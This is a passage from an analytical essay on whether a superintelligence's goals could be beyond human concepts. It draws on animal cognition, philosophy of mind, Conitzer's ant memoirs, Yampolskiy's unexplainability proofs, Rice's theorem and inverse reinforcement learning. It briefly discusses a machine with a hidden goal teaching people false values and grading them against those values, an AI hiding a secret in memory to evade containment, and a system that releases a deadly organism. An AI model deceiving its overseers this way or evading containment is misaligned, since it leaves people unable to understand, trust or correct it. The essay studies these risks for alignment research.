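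Some researchers think animals lack the ability to reason systematically about relations. For example, two identical squares are a better match for two identical circles than for a triangle beside a star, because each matching pair consists of two identical shapes, even though circles don't look like squares. A mind that can reason this way in general can also separate roles from whoever fills them. It can understand that a homeowner who owes a bank money is in a different position from a bank that owes a homeowner money. A dog without this ability would never understand a mortgage, even if it could read its owner's face well.

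Most of the published commentaries opposed Penn and colleagues. Bownds (2008), in a blog post about the exchange, noted that several commentators cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Suddendorf (2008) thinks the difference between human and animal minds looks like a break only because the species closest to us have died out, and that it is too early to reduce it to one trait. Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts much of the evidence but asks whether the difference comes from external symbols, such as words, rather than from the brain alone. Penn and colleagues had attributed a mistake to Darwin in their original title, but in their reply they concluded that their hypothesis was closer to his views than to those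 of many of their contemporaries.

If animal and human minds differ only in degree, a mind above ours might keep track of more relations and follow longer chains of reasons. People could then understand some of its purposes, and more of them with notes and enough time. Other purposes could still be beyond us, just as a dog can't understand its owner's mortgage even if their minds differ only in degree.

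If humans differ from apes in kind, the step from apes to humans is a precedent for another step beyond us. This is the best support animal research offers for the idea that a superintelligence could have goals beyond our concepts, but it rests on a single case. The details of the proposal also weaken it, because once a mind can combine symbols into new structures, it isn't obvious what ability the next step would add. Defenders of the universality claim think that no explanation would remain out of such a mind's reach.

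If Lupyan is right, people might extend their understanding by inventing better notation, as they did with algebra. If Suddendorf is right about the missing relatives, a superintelligence might be easier to understand, provided that less capable systems came first and people could study them.

### Several gaps

The gap between humans and animals is different for each animal, so each supports a different prediction about how we would relate to a superintelligence. If we were like yeast, we would not know there was anything to understand, but we already do. If we were like ants, we might notice blocked roads and failing power supplies without realising that they were part of one project. The comparison with dogs suggests that we could become very good at following signals a machine intended for us, but this would help us only as long as the machine meant us well.

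Apes are the most useful comparison for the claim about goals because they seem to understand part of what a person is doing. If we understood a superintelligence as apes understand us, we could often tell what it was trying to do next, and perhaps what it did not know, but we might miss the reason. This comparison may still underestimate us, because people can suspect that they have missed a reason, ask about it and test the answer, while a chimpanzee in an experiment gives no sign of such a suspicion.

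## Whether a goal could lie beyond human concepts

Philosophers have long asked whether there are reasons that no amount of questioning would uncover. They have mostly discussed this in connection with consciousness and foreign languages, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to goals.

### Rats, bats and lions

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided the questions that puzzle us into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. His favourite example is a rat in a maze, which can learn to turn at every second junction but can't be trained to turn at junctions two, three, five, seven and eleven, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects people to have similar limits because our minds are biological too. The genes that make an embryo grow arms stop it from growing wings, and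 in the same way a mind well suited to learning languages will be badly suited to learning something else.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. The property itself can be ordinary, and one that is closed to rats may be open to monkeys. McGinn's example is whatever feature of the brain produces consciousness. He argued that we could not find this feature through introspection, which doesn't reveal neurons, or by observing the brain, which doesn't reveal feelings.

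Critics dispute the step from "every mind has limits" to "some truths lie permanently outside ours". Arms have limits too, they argue, but people lift forty-tonne containers with cranes, and tools might extend our minds in a similar way. Daniel Dennett objected that prime numbers don't baffle a rat, because it can't even ask about them, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to be baffled. This is a good reply to the comparison with animals, but people who can ask what a machine's goals are may still be unable to understand the answer.

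Like McGinn, the philosopher Thomas Nagel emphasises how limited our present concepts are for understanding consciousness. His most famous example, from 1974, is a bat. As a review in The New York Review of Books summarises the argument, we could know all about the brain mechanisms behind the bat's sonar and still have no idea what the experience is like. Nagel concluded more broadly that there may be facts that humans could never represent, even if the species lasted for ever.

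If a machine had experiences unlike ours and wanted more of one kind, we would be like someone born without a sense of smell who works for a perfumer. She can say which scent he is after, predict from his notes which batches he will reject, and order the right ingredients, but she can't experience what makes the scent appealing. The bat example is therefore a reason to expect that we might fail to appreciate a machine's goal, but a much weaker reason to expect that we couldn't state the goal or predict behaviour from it.

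In a lecture published by the Tanner Lectures (2024), Nagel also describes how we can get beyond our own viewpoint by stepping back from our view of something and forming a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. Astronomers did this when they explained the sun's apparent motion by the turning of the planet they were standing on. We can repeat this process without needing a new brain, but nobody knows whether it could lead us to every concept.

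In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. The remark is about shared life more than missing concepts. Shortly before it, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but still can't make sense of its people. His argument assumes that understanding a speaker requires sharing his way of life, which is disputed. John Aspinall, a gambler who kept big cats, reportedly replied that Wittgenstein had obviously not spent much time with lions. He had a point, since a keeper knows when a lion wants food, shade or to be left alone. But keepers and lions both get hungry and a machine doesn't, so Aspinall's reply may not apply to a superintelligence.

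### The universality claim

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such limits exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers and claims that, given time and tools, they can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch points out that some systems become universal after a small change. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, and Roman numerals are only somewhat better. But once people had ten digits whose value depended on their position, they could write any whole number, so no later system could write more of them. Deutsch thinks that human thought has gone through a similar change. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a related point about symbolic language, which he calls a "zero-to-one difference" between people and chimpanzees. Any educated person can learn a good deal of physics, while chimpanzees can't learn any. A machine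 that was just better at language than we are wouldn't differ from us in that way.

Deutsch also argues that if part of the world were beyond explanation, it would affect the part that we can explain, and our explanations would then hold only by luck. He considers belief in an unexplainable part no better than belief in magic. But another mind could understand something that humans can't explain. A machine whose goal we couldn't grasp would still be an ordinary physical object, and a cleverer being might explain it without appealing to magic.

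The universality claim is therefore true by definition if "can be explained" means that humans could follow the explanation. If the phrase means that some possible mind could follow it, the claim needs an argument, and the history of numerals is only an analogy for it.

Other defenders of the claim appeal to universal computation:

1. A person with a pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation.
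2. Some computation would reproduce everything that happens in a superintelligence, including its thinking.
3. So a person could carry out any thought that the superintelligence has.
4. To carry out a thought is to understand it.
5. Therefore, a person could understand any thought that the superintelligence has, including its thoughts about its goals.

The first premise is close to how Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, by analysing what a human clerk does when following rules. The fourth is much more doubtful. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules for manipulating the characters. The answers satisfy Chinese speakers, but the man does not know what they mean. Many philosophers reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the question here is whether the man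 himself understands it.

The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "unlimited time". A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word that it writes. Someone who did one of these a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word, and would probably learn nothing about why the model produced it.

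Deutsch wouldn't recommend simulating the machine as a way to understand it. He thinks people understand things by inventing explanations, which are usually far shorter than simulations. We can know why a kettle boils without following every molecule in it. But the argument from computation shows only that we could simulate the machine in principle. We would need some other reason to think that a short explanation exists.

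Commenters on *AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about what would happen if there were no short explanation. EHeller pointed out that remembering something is different from understanding it, since he had understood *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it. The_Duck suggested that some concepts might take 100,000 pages to write down, with each page making sense only to someone who had most of the others in mind. Reading that much at an ordinary speed would take about 2,000 hours, or one working year, so the difficulty would be keeping enough of it in mind to understand it. Armok_GoB accepted that an immortal reader with a planet's worth of paper could simulate such a mind, but denied that this would be the same as understanding it while remaining human.

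Nobody has produced an example of The_Duck's kind of concept. People have found ways to divide up the enormous bodies of knowledge they have built. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and others use the result without having read most of the proof. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people keep working on subjects that divide well and abandon the rest.

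Deutsch can reply that computers, or even implants, could give people more memory and speed. That may be true, but a goal that only an enhanced person could grasp would still be beyond everyone now alive.

### Davidson and the untranslatable mind

Donald Davidson's objection to radically alien concepts targets the idea that different cultures or periods organise experience with incompatible "conceptual schemes", and it doesn't depend on how clever people are. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he links schemes to languages, so a truly different scheme would belong to speakers whose language we couldn't translate. He observes that the usual examples undermine themselves. For instance, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

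Davidson argues that if we could translate none of the noises someone made, we would have no grounds for calling them speech. To assert something, a speaker needs detailed beliefs and intentions, including the intention to present himself as believing what he says, and we could hardly identify these without translating his words. Davidson also argues that when translation fails only in places, we can make sense of the failure only against a background of shared belief, because we have to assume that a speaker is right about most things before we can work out what he means by anything he says.

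Desires are among these attitudes, so the argument applies to goals. It implies that we could never have good evidence that a mind exists if we could not identify any of its beliefs or desires. Yudkowsky's example of a visitor to an alien planet is consistent with this. The visitor recognises intelligence in a machine without translating a word, but he does so by attributing to its makers a purpose he can state, which is to transmit force through gears.

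Critics dispute the step from what we could recognise to what could exist. Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel objects to as the claim that nothing can exist unless someone with roughly our mental capacities could conceive that it exists. Nagel objected by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. The general theory of relativity would be true in their world even though none of them could conceive of it, and there may likewise be truths that we could not conceive of. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) challenges a different step, using Davidson's own work to argue that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if there are no untranslatable languages.

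A superintelligence that people built would probably speak to us in English, so we could translate at least part of what it thought. Davidson's argument is a reason to doubt that all its desires could be beyond our understanding. But the argument doesn't rule out a machine that discusses the weather intelligibly and has one goal it can't express in our words.

An anonymous commenter on *AI risk* tried to rule that out too. The commenter imagined a machine that learns its first language from us and later comes to think in sentences that English can't express. The commenter argued that if the machine could explain such a sentence to itself in its first language, it could explain it to us in the same way, and if it couldn't, it could never have learned what the sentence meant.

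Armok_GoB objected that we learn many words by noticing a pattern in the world, without defining them using older words. A machine could do this with patterns too large for us to notice. Another commenter, Shmi, asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that English translates into the calls of our ape ancestors. The first commenter replied that those calls were not a language. That is reasonable, but it assumes there will be no further step like the one from calls to language.

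Davidson discusses a similar chain, in which perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. People who relied on one AI system to explain the goals of a more capable one would face the same question.

### Long plans and short goals

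Even if there are concepts we can't acquire, a superintelligence's goals might not involve them. Armok_GoB thought it obvious that such a machine would have concepts we lack, but considered it a separate question whether its goals would refer to them.

Suppose a machine's goal is to find out whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). A schoolchild can understand this goal, even though the machine's plan might include a proof too long for anyone to read and a kind of power station nobody has thought of. Much of the evidence that machines are hard to understand is about plans and decisions like these rather than goals. Yampolskiy's impossibility results concern explanations of decisions, and the concepts that chess grandmasters have learned from a superhuman program are for choosing moves in a game whose goal they already knew.

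Shmi argued for incomprehensible goals by comparing species. An amoeba can't comprehend a fish, a fish can't comprehend a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can't comprehend us. Goals become more complex at each level, and Shmi saw no reason why this progression should end with people. The commenter nshepperd replied that natural selection usually changes a species' goals by adding to them, and that more intelligent animals can manage more subgoals. Neither fact is much evidence about a machine that somebody built. Another commenter, pragmatist, noticed that the ability to explain goals also increases along the progression. Fish can't explain anything to amoebas, but people can get simple goals across to chimpanzees and dogs, so a superintelligence might be extraordinarily good at explaining itself to us. Pragmatist did not claim to know which trend would have the greater effect.

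A goal would be beyond us if it were defined in terms of something for which we have no concept. Armok_GoB imagined a quantity called "untranslatable 92", which a machine could convey only by giving us 10²⁰ recordings, each a thousand hours long and labelled with the amount of untranslatable 92 in it. Playing them one after another would take about 800 million times the age of the universe. We could truthfully say that the machine's goal was to maximize untranslatable 92, but we wouldn't understand what that meant.

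Bostrom's point that simple goals are easier to build in doesn't rule out a goal beyond human concepts, because simplicity depends on the concepts one starts with. If training gave a system an internal measure of untranslatable 92, a preference for more of it might be as simple for that system as a preference for paperclips is for us. This is possible in principle, though nobody has shown that it has happened.

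Some people who say that superintelligent minds are beyond us still predict what those minds will want. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who wants more intelligence in the world, told Shapira that we can't predict how a superintelligence thinks. But he was sure that it wouldn't fill the universe with paperclips, because that would be boring, and he expected more intelligent agents to end up with the goal of having more intelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence would have a goal that humans can easily understand.

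### Humans aligned with ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants, and asks what it would mean for it to serve us. He imagines that ants have somehow got people to serve them, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by those people, who all do what their arrangement with the ants requires. He sets aside whether a superintelligence would obey us, whether anyone could build it to do so, and whether serving us would be good for it. He also rules out improving the ants' brains.

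In the first memoir, people help their ant colony by building bridges and spearing anteaters, tasks the ants already have concepts for. But these people never study the world, so when a disease strikes, they don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse.

The people in the second memoir are free to choose their own methods, and they take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would be better off without these inventive helpers, but nobody could explain an anteater farm to them, even afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about paperclips, where we can see in hindsight what we should have expected.

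The next three memoirs let people study but restrict what they may do with their knowledge. In the third, they may learn whatever they like in their spare time but must help the ants only in the old ways. This prevents anteater farms, but it also means that people identify a fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. As the colonies die, people have fewer bridges to build and more time to study.

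In the fourth memoir, people may only inform the ants, much as some researchers propose building AI that answers questions and never acts. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infection. In the fifth, people may act on their own theories, as long as the ants could recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which is more than anyone did in the earlier memoirs. But they may not use an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies die, as they do in the fourth memoir.

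In the sixth memoir, people may use any methods that leave the anthill and the rest of the ants' surroundings unchanged. They take every precaution against new diseases, start work on meteorites and volcanoes, and fill Mars with laboratories. The ants get protection on a scale they can't imagine, but the ants have to stay on Earth, even if they would have accepted slightly different anthills in exchange for other planets.

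The people in the last memoir try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything that people understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The memoir's author helps build the spaceships and hasn't had time to study all the theories. The ants can now benefit from anything people discover, but they have little say in what happens to them. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand these possibilities would have to be very different from real ants.

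The memoirs illustrate incomprehensible means better than incomprehensible goals. The people with the farms want to kill anteaters. Conitzer's ants have some idea of defence against predators, but they can't understand the farming. Only the Council clearly pursues things the ants have no concept of, and it does so because it is trying to serve them. Similarly, a superintelligence might acquire a goal beyond our concepts because we asked it for whatever we would want if we knew more.

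How worrying this is depends on whether we could ever be like Conitzer's ants. He assumes for the sake of argument that we could, and his evidence is that people have made little progress in a century towards understanding quantum physics intuitively. But physicists can state the theory, make very accurate predictions with it and use it to build lasers. If we understood a superintelligence's goal that well, we would know a great deal about it, even without an intuitive feel for it.

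The memoirs would also end differently if people took the place of the ants. Suppose a machine that could only give advice had told seventeenth-century surgeons to boil their instruments. They could have tested the advice by comparing the patients of surgeons who followed it with the patients of those who didn't, even though no one yet understood bacteria. People also take drugs whose chemistry they don't understand, because they can tell whether they get better. So we could allow a superintelligence to take any action whose results we would recognise as good. But this rule would protect us only from harms we can detect. An anteater farm might pass it, because to the ants it would look like a series of successful defences.

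Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, recommends a standard that has the same weakness. He doubts that machines with general intelligence would typically represent the world enough like we do to agree with us about values, any more than other animals do. He would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People could apply this standard without understanding the machine's values, but its weakness is that the ants might also have found life near the farms acceptable.

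Conitzer grants that people might also accept one of the less alarming arrangements and miss many of the universe's opportunities, as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up.

### The systems that researchers may have in mind

Many alignment researchers work on methods that resemble arrangements in the memoirs. Conitzer suspects that these researchers often have a more modest system in mind, and he offers five possibilities. He doesn't conclude that their work is pointless.

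The system might be only slightly better than us at everything. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then follow its decisions with enough effort and help. Conitzer doubts that machines would stop so close to our level. He finds it more realistic that a system might be far ahead of us in particular abilities, such as engineering, while understanding the world less well in other ways. It could release an organism that killed everyone and then fail to keep itself running for more than a year. Or it might only imitate people, with no deep understanding, and still be dangerous because of its speed and scale.

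Another possibility is a system that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is. Conitzer expects such a system to know about as little as the people who might hope for its help in controlling its successor. Finally, a system vastly more intelligent than us might fail to understand what it is like to be human, just as a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red.

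Any of these systems could have a strange, unknown or hidden goal, but nothing in Conitzer's descriptions requires a goal that people could never grasp, so research aimed at these systems doesn't have to solve the ants' problem. For a true superintelligence, he thinks we may have to answer some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts. If there are, he would feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a machine that was more likely than we are to discover those facts.

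### Ranking possible futures

TheOtherDave, another commenter on *AI risk*, suggested a way to test whether somebody had understood a machine's goal. The machine explains its values as well as it can. It then describes several possible futures, in about a thousand words each, and asks the person to rank them by the machine's preferences. TheOtherDave expected to do significantly better after the explanation than before it, and didn't expect anything similar to work with a chimpanzee.

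Ten futures make 45 pairs to put in order. Someone who guessed at random would get about half of them right on average, and 34 or more right only about one time in forty. A sensible guess about what machines want might beat chance even without the explanation, so the person should rank one set before hearing it and a new set afterwards.

Shmi doubted that the machine could set the test, because human language would be inadequate for describing the futures. Shmi also suggested that "goals" might not be the right word for whatever the machine had. TheOtherDave replied that the word didn't matter, and he was happy to use "fleem" instead. If the machine used something to choose between futures, it could teach him to choose more as it did. People could also avoid the language problem by writing the descriptions themselves and having the machine rank them.

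A good score would be evidence that the explanation had taught us something about the machine's preferences, and that we could use it to predict choices we hadn't seen before. That is more than we could do if the yeast argument were right. But a person could get a good score by learning a rule of thumb, such as "it prefers futures with more computers", that matched the machine's preferences in the futures tested but not in others. Shmi thought a superintelligence might give us a simplified version of its values, like a set of commandments, and we might pass the test by learning those. Similarly, a dog that knows its owner prefers unchewed shoes could pass a very easy version of the test without understanding that shoes cost money.

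The test also relies on the machine's honesty. It compares the person's ranking with the one the machine reports, so a machine with a hidden goal could teach us values it doesn't hold and grade our answers against them. Checking the reported ranking against what the machine does when it has a real choice would make this deception harder.

A bad score would be as hard to interpret as any other failure to identify a goal. We would learn more from a machine that showed no preference among the futures people described to it, but still worked hard to bring something about. Its goal might depend entirely on differences we have no words for. But we would first have to rule out that it was refusing to answer, or that nobody had yet thought to describe the future it wanted.

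## Mathematical results on explaining decisions and inferring goals

Conitzer assumed for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Some computer scientists have tried to prove something close to that. Most of the mathematics they use is sound, but it is about decisions, programs or behaviour, and conclusions about goals require further argument.

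### Explanations that cannot be shortened

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls a system unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation, even if given one.

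His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An applicant learns nothing useful from a list of all hundred facts and their weights. She can understand an explanation based only on her income, but the other 99 facts also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy turns this trade-off into a proof by treating explanation as a kind of compression:

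1. A system's program and its input completely determine its decision.
2. We can write the program and the input as one long string of bits.
3. A useful explanation must be shorter than this string, or it is just a copy of the system.
4. A completely accurate explanation must lose nothing relevant, so it must compress the string without loss.
5. Some strings can't be compressed without loss.
6. Therefore, some decisions have no explanation that is both useful and completely accurate.

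The fifth premise follows from counting. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter strings (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string). If every three-bit string had a shorter code, at least two would share a code, and nobody could tell from the code which string it stood for.

More generally, there are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one by k bits or more means giving it a code of at most n − k bits, and there are only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such codes. The proportion of strings that any method can shorten this much is therefore at most

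(2^(n−k+1) − 1) / 2^n, which is less than 2^(1−k).

If k is 10, this is less than 1 in 512, or under 0.2%. Almost no strings can be shortened by even ten bits.

So a complete record of how a system reached a decision may have to be about as long as the system itself. But an explanation can be accurate without being complete, contrary to what the fourth premise assumes. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the system would have approved her loan if she had earned £4,000 more. That can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network, and the bank can check it by raising her income by that amount in the input and running the system again.

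The counting argument also covers all possible strings, most of which have no pattern, while real decisions come from systems that people designed or trained to exploit patterns. The first billion digits of pi look random, but a page of code can print them. Engineers can often round each number in a trained network from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of performance, so a lot of the detail in those numbers hardly affects how well the network works.

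Length is a poor measure of difficulty. A record of a million coin tosses can't be shortened much, but there is nothing in it to understand. A short equation may take years to learn. In his survey of earlier work, Yampolskiy quotes a similar remark, that Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string) measures how much information the string contains, not how hard that information is to understand.

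Yampolskiy considers whether a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain. He objects that these wouldn't always be the best decisions, which is true, but his proof doesn't show how much worse they would be. A hospital might accept a slightly worse treatment plan that its doctors can check.

The argument is weaker still when applied to goals. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so a full record of three minutes' thought would list some 36 billion positions, but we can know that its goal was to win without reading that record. A goal could in principle be incompressible, such as a ranking of a billion outcomes with no pattern, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect one.

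### Minds with more states than ours

Yampolskiy applies the same counting argument to whole minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. A person who tried to represent each state of a larger mind with a different state of her own would run out, so some of its states would look the same to her. He concludes that she could never fully understand the larger mind.

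That follows if fully understanding something means having a separate mental state for each of its states, but people don't understand anything that way. A large data centre full of blank disks has more possible states than a human brain, on the usual estimates of how much a brain can store, and it isn't mysterious. The argument also implies that you can't fully understand your sister, because her brain has about as many states as yours and representing them all would leave you no room to think about anything else. But you may still know one of her goals, such as becoming a doctor, without representing all those states.

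Yampolskiy also matches decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved within a given system of axioms, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions can't be explained. He concedes that a decision and its matching conjecture need not be about the same thing. An unprovable statement about numbers might therefore correspond to a decision to turn left at the traffic lights, which may have a simple explanation. Any decision that a computer has made also has at least one exact account, the finite list of steps that led to it.

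He relies less on mathematics when he argues that people would fail to understand explanations they were given. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to a scientist teaching quantum physics to a small child, which is another argument from analogy. He also points out that simple automata can't recognise patterns that more powerful ones can. But he grants that people with infinite time would be in the same class as the machines, which is close to the universality claim. He therefore concludes that people would fail in practice, because they lack the memory and the time.

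### A proposed physical limit

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive a limit on understanding from physics. Li works at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and starts from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A mind with a limited supply of power can therefore erase only so many bits in a given time. Li calls this limit the Semantic Constant:

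B ≈ P × Δt / (k_B T ln 2)

Here P is the mind's maximum power and Δt is the time available. Li claims that a mind can grasp a change as a single meaningful step only if its shortest description is no longer than B. A superintelligence with a much larger B could follow steps that we could not. We might be able to check that its plans had worked, but we would never know why they worked.

Landauer's principle is well-established physics and limits how fast a mind can erase information, but the link to understanding is Li's own. Li promises a proof of the limit in the abstract but introduces the Semantic Constant as a postulate. Heat depends on how many bits a process erases, and a process with a very short description, such as printing the digits of pi, can erase an enormous number of them.

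The limit is also far too high to explain why people get confused. Li puts the human brain's power use at about 20 watts, which at body temperature gives a limit of roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the limit would allow a person to take in about 400 million such models every second. People's real difficulties, such as holding only a handful of things in mind at once, have little to do with heat, and pencil and paper help with them.

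Li accepts that people could follow a complicated plan if it could be divided into small enough steps. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only for plans that can't be divided this way, and Li doesn't show that any real plan is like this. The paper's famous example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake, but this shows only that they didn't understand the move at the time.

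Li starts from the idea that finite creatures understand the world by ignoring most of its detail. This idea is a good reply to Yampolskiy's argument about larger minds.

### What no general checker can decide

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

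No safety checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever launch a missile. If one could, it could also tell whether any program stops. Someone could take a program that has nothing to do with missiles and add a line at the end that launches one. The new program would launch a missile exactly when the original finishes, so the checker's result would show whether the original stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

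Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, examines a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary machine was intelligent or safely contained. Fox thinks they applied the theorem too widely. It covers what he calls semantic traits, which depend only on a machine's outputs, but not syntactic traits, which depend on how the machine works, such as its number of internal states, which anyone can count.

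Fox suspects that intelligence is partly syntactic, because we would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Containment may also be partly syntactic, because a machine could write a secret into its memory and erase it before answering, and someone watching the memory could read the secret even though the machine never output it. If these traits are partly syntactic, Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle whether they are decidable. Fox doesn't show that they are, and he expects containment to be undecidable.

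All these results concern a procedure that works for every program. As Fox stresses, they don't rule out deciding the question for a particular program. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he grants that a fixed program for noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer could check them all.

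Engineers can also prove things about much larger programs if they write the programs to make proofs possible. In 2009 researchers in Australia announced a proof that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code. The developers of a superintelligence could similarly refuse to run any program without such a proof, and Rice's theorem would not prevent this.

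But nobody knows how to train a superintelligence that can be checked like this. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and "never harms anyone" is not exact enough. If a goal were beyond our concepts, we couldn't state it at all.

It isn't clear that Rice's theorem applies to goals, because the theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior. Two machines could give the same output for every input and still have different goals. Having a particular goal would then be a syntactic property, and watching what a machine does would not be enough to identify its goal.

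### Many goals for one record of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is the best possible, and there are usually many. Martin's lecture slides on the subject give an extreme example, a reward that is the same everywhere. It fits any behaviour because every choice earns the same reward.

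Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change what the agent prefers. Watching an agent in many different environments can remove much of the rest, if it always acts optimally. In a single environment, even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, offer a solution for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness. If such an agent chooses one option nine times out of ten, we learn both which option it prefers and how strongly.

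The problem is much harder if the agent may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about machines that try to learn what people want, but its argument applies equally to people who try to learn what a machine wants. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. We see only the behaviour, so we have to infer both from it.

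Suppose a café records one customer's orders. She might value coffee at 2, tea at 1 and water at 0, and always choose the drink she values most. Or she might value coffee at −2, tea at −1 and water at 0, and always choose the drink she values least.

| Drinks on offer | Her order | Likes coffee, chooses the best | Dislikes coffee, chooses the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | Coffee | 2 is more than 1 | −2 is less than −1 |
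| Tea or water | Tea | 1 is more than 0 | −1 is less than 0 |
| Coffee or water | Coffee | 2 is more than 0 | −2 is less than 0 |

Both explanations fit every order so far and will fit every future one, because reversing all of someone's values and then reversing how she acts on them leaves her behaviour unchanged. She might also have no preferences and order whatever comes first in the alphabet. The café could test that by offering apple juice, but if she still ordered coffee, someone could replace the alphabetical rule with a list of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

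Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she dislikes coffee, values honesty and always does the opposite of what she values, she will say she loves coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't help either. The perverse explanation of the café's record needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Another very simple explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. That would fit anything she did, so we learn nothing from it. A realistic account of a person, with her habits, lapses and biases, would probably be longer than that, though this is a conjecture.

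These results are a bigger problem for understanding an agent's goals than for predicting its behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that when two theories in physics make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. Similarly, the café can order enough coffee without knowing whether its customer likes it. But a friend who wants to buy her a treat needs to know, and so does anyone who plans to make her more rational. If she dislikes coffee and has been choosing the worst option, she would switch to water once she stopped doing so, even though her values stayed the same.

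Most rival explanations, however, eventually predict different behaviour. Someone who likes coffee and someone who likes any hot drink with caffeine may both order coffee for years, and their orders will differ only when the café runs out of it. People face this more ordinary uncertainty when they use a machine's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### What breaks the tie

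Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what goals an agent is likely to have or what counts as acting rationally, and that these can't be learned from behaviour alone. The most useful one here is that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which anyone who calls a machine superintelligent in Bostrom's sense already assumes. This assumption rules out the customer who always chooses the worst drink, but it leaves the many goals that Ng and Russell found could explain a perfectly rational agent's behaviour.

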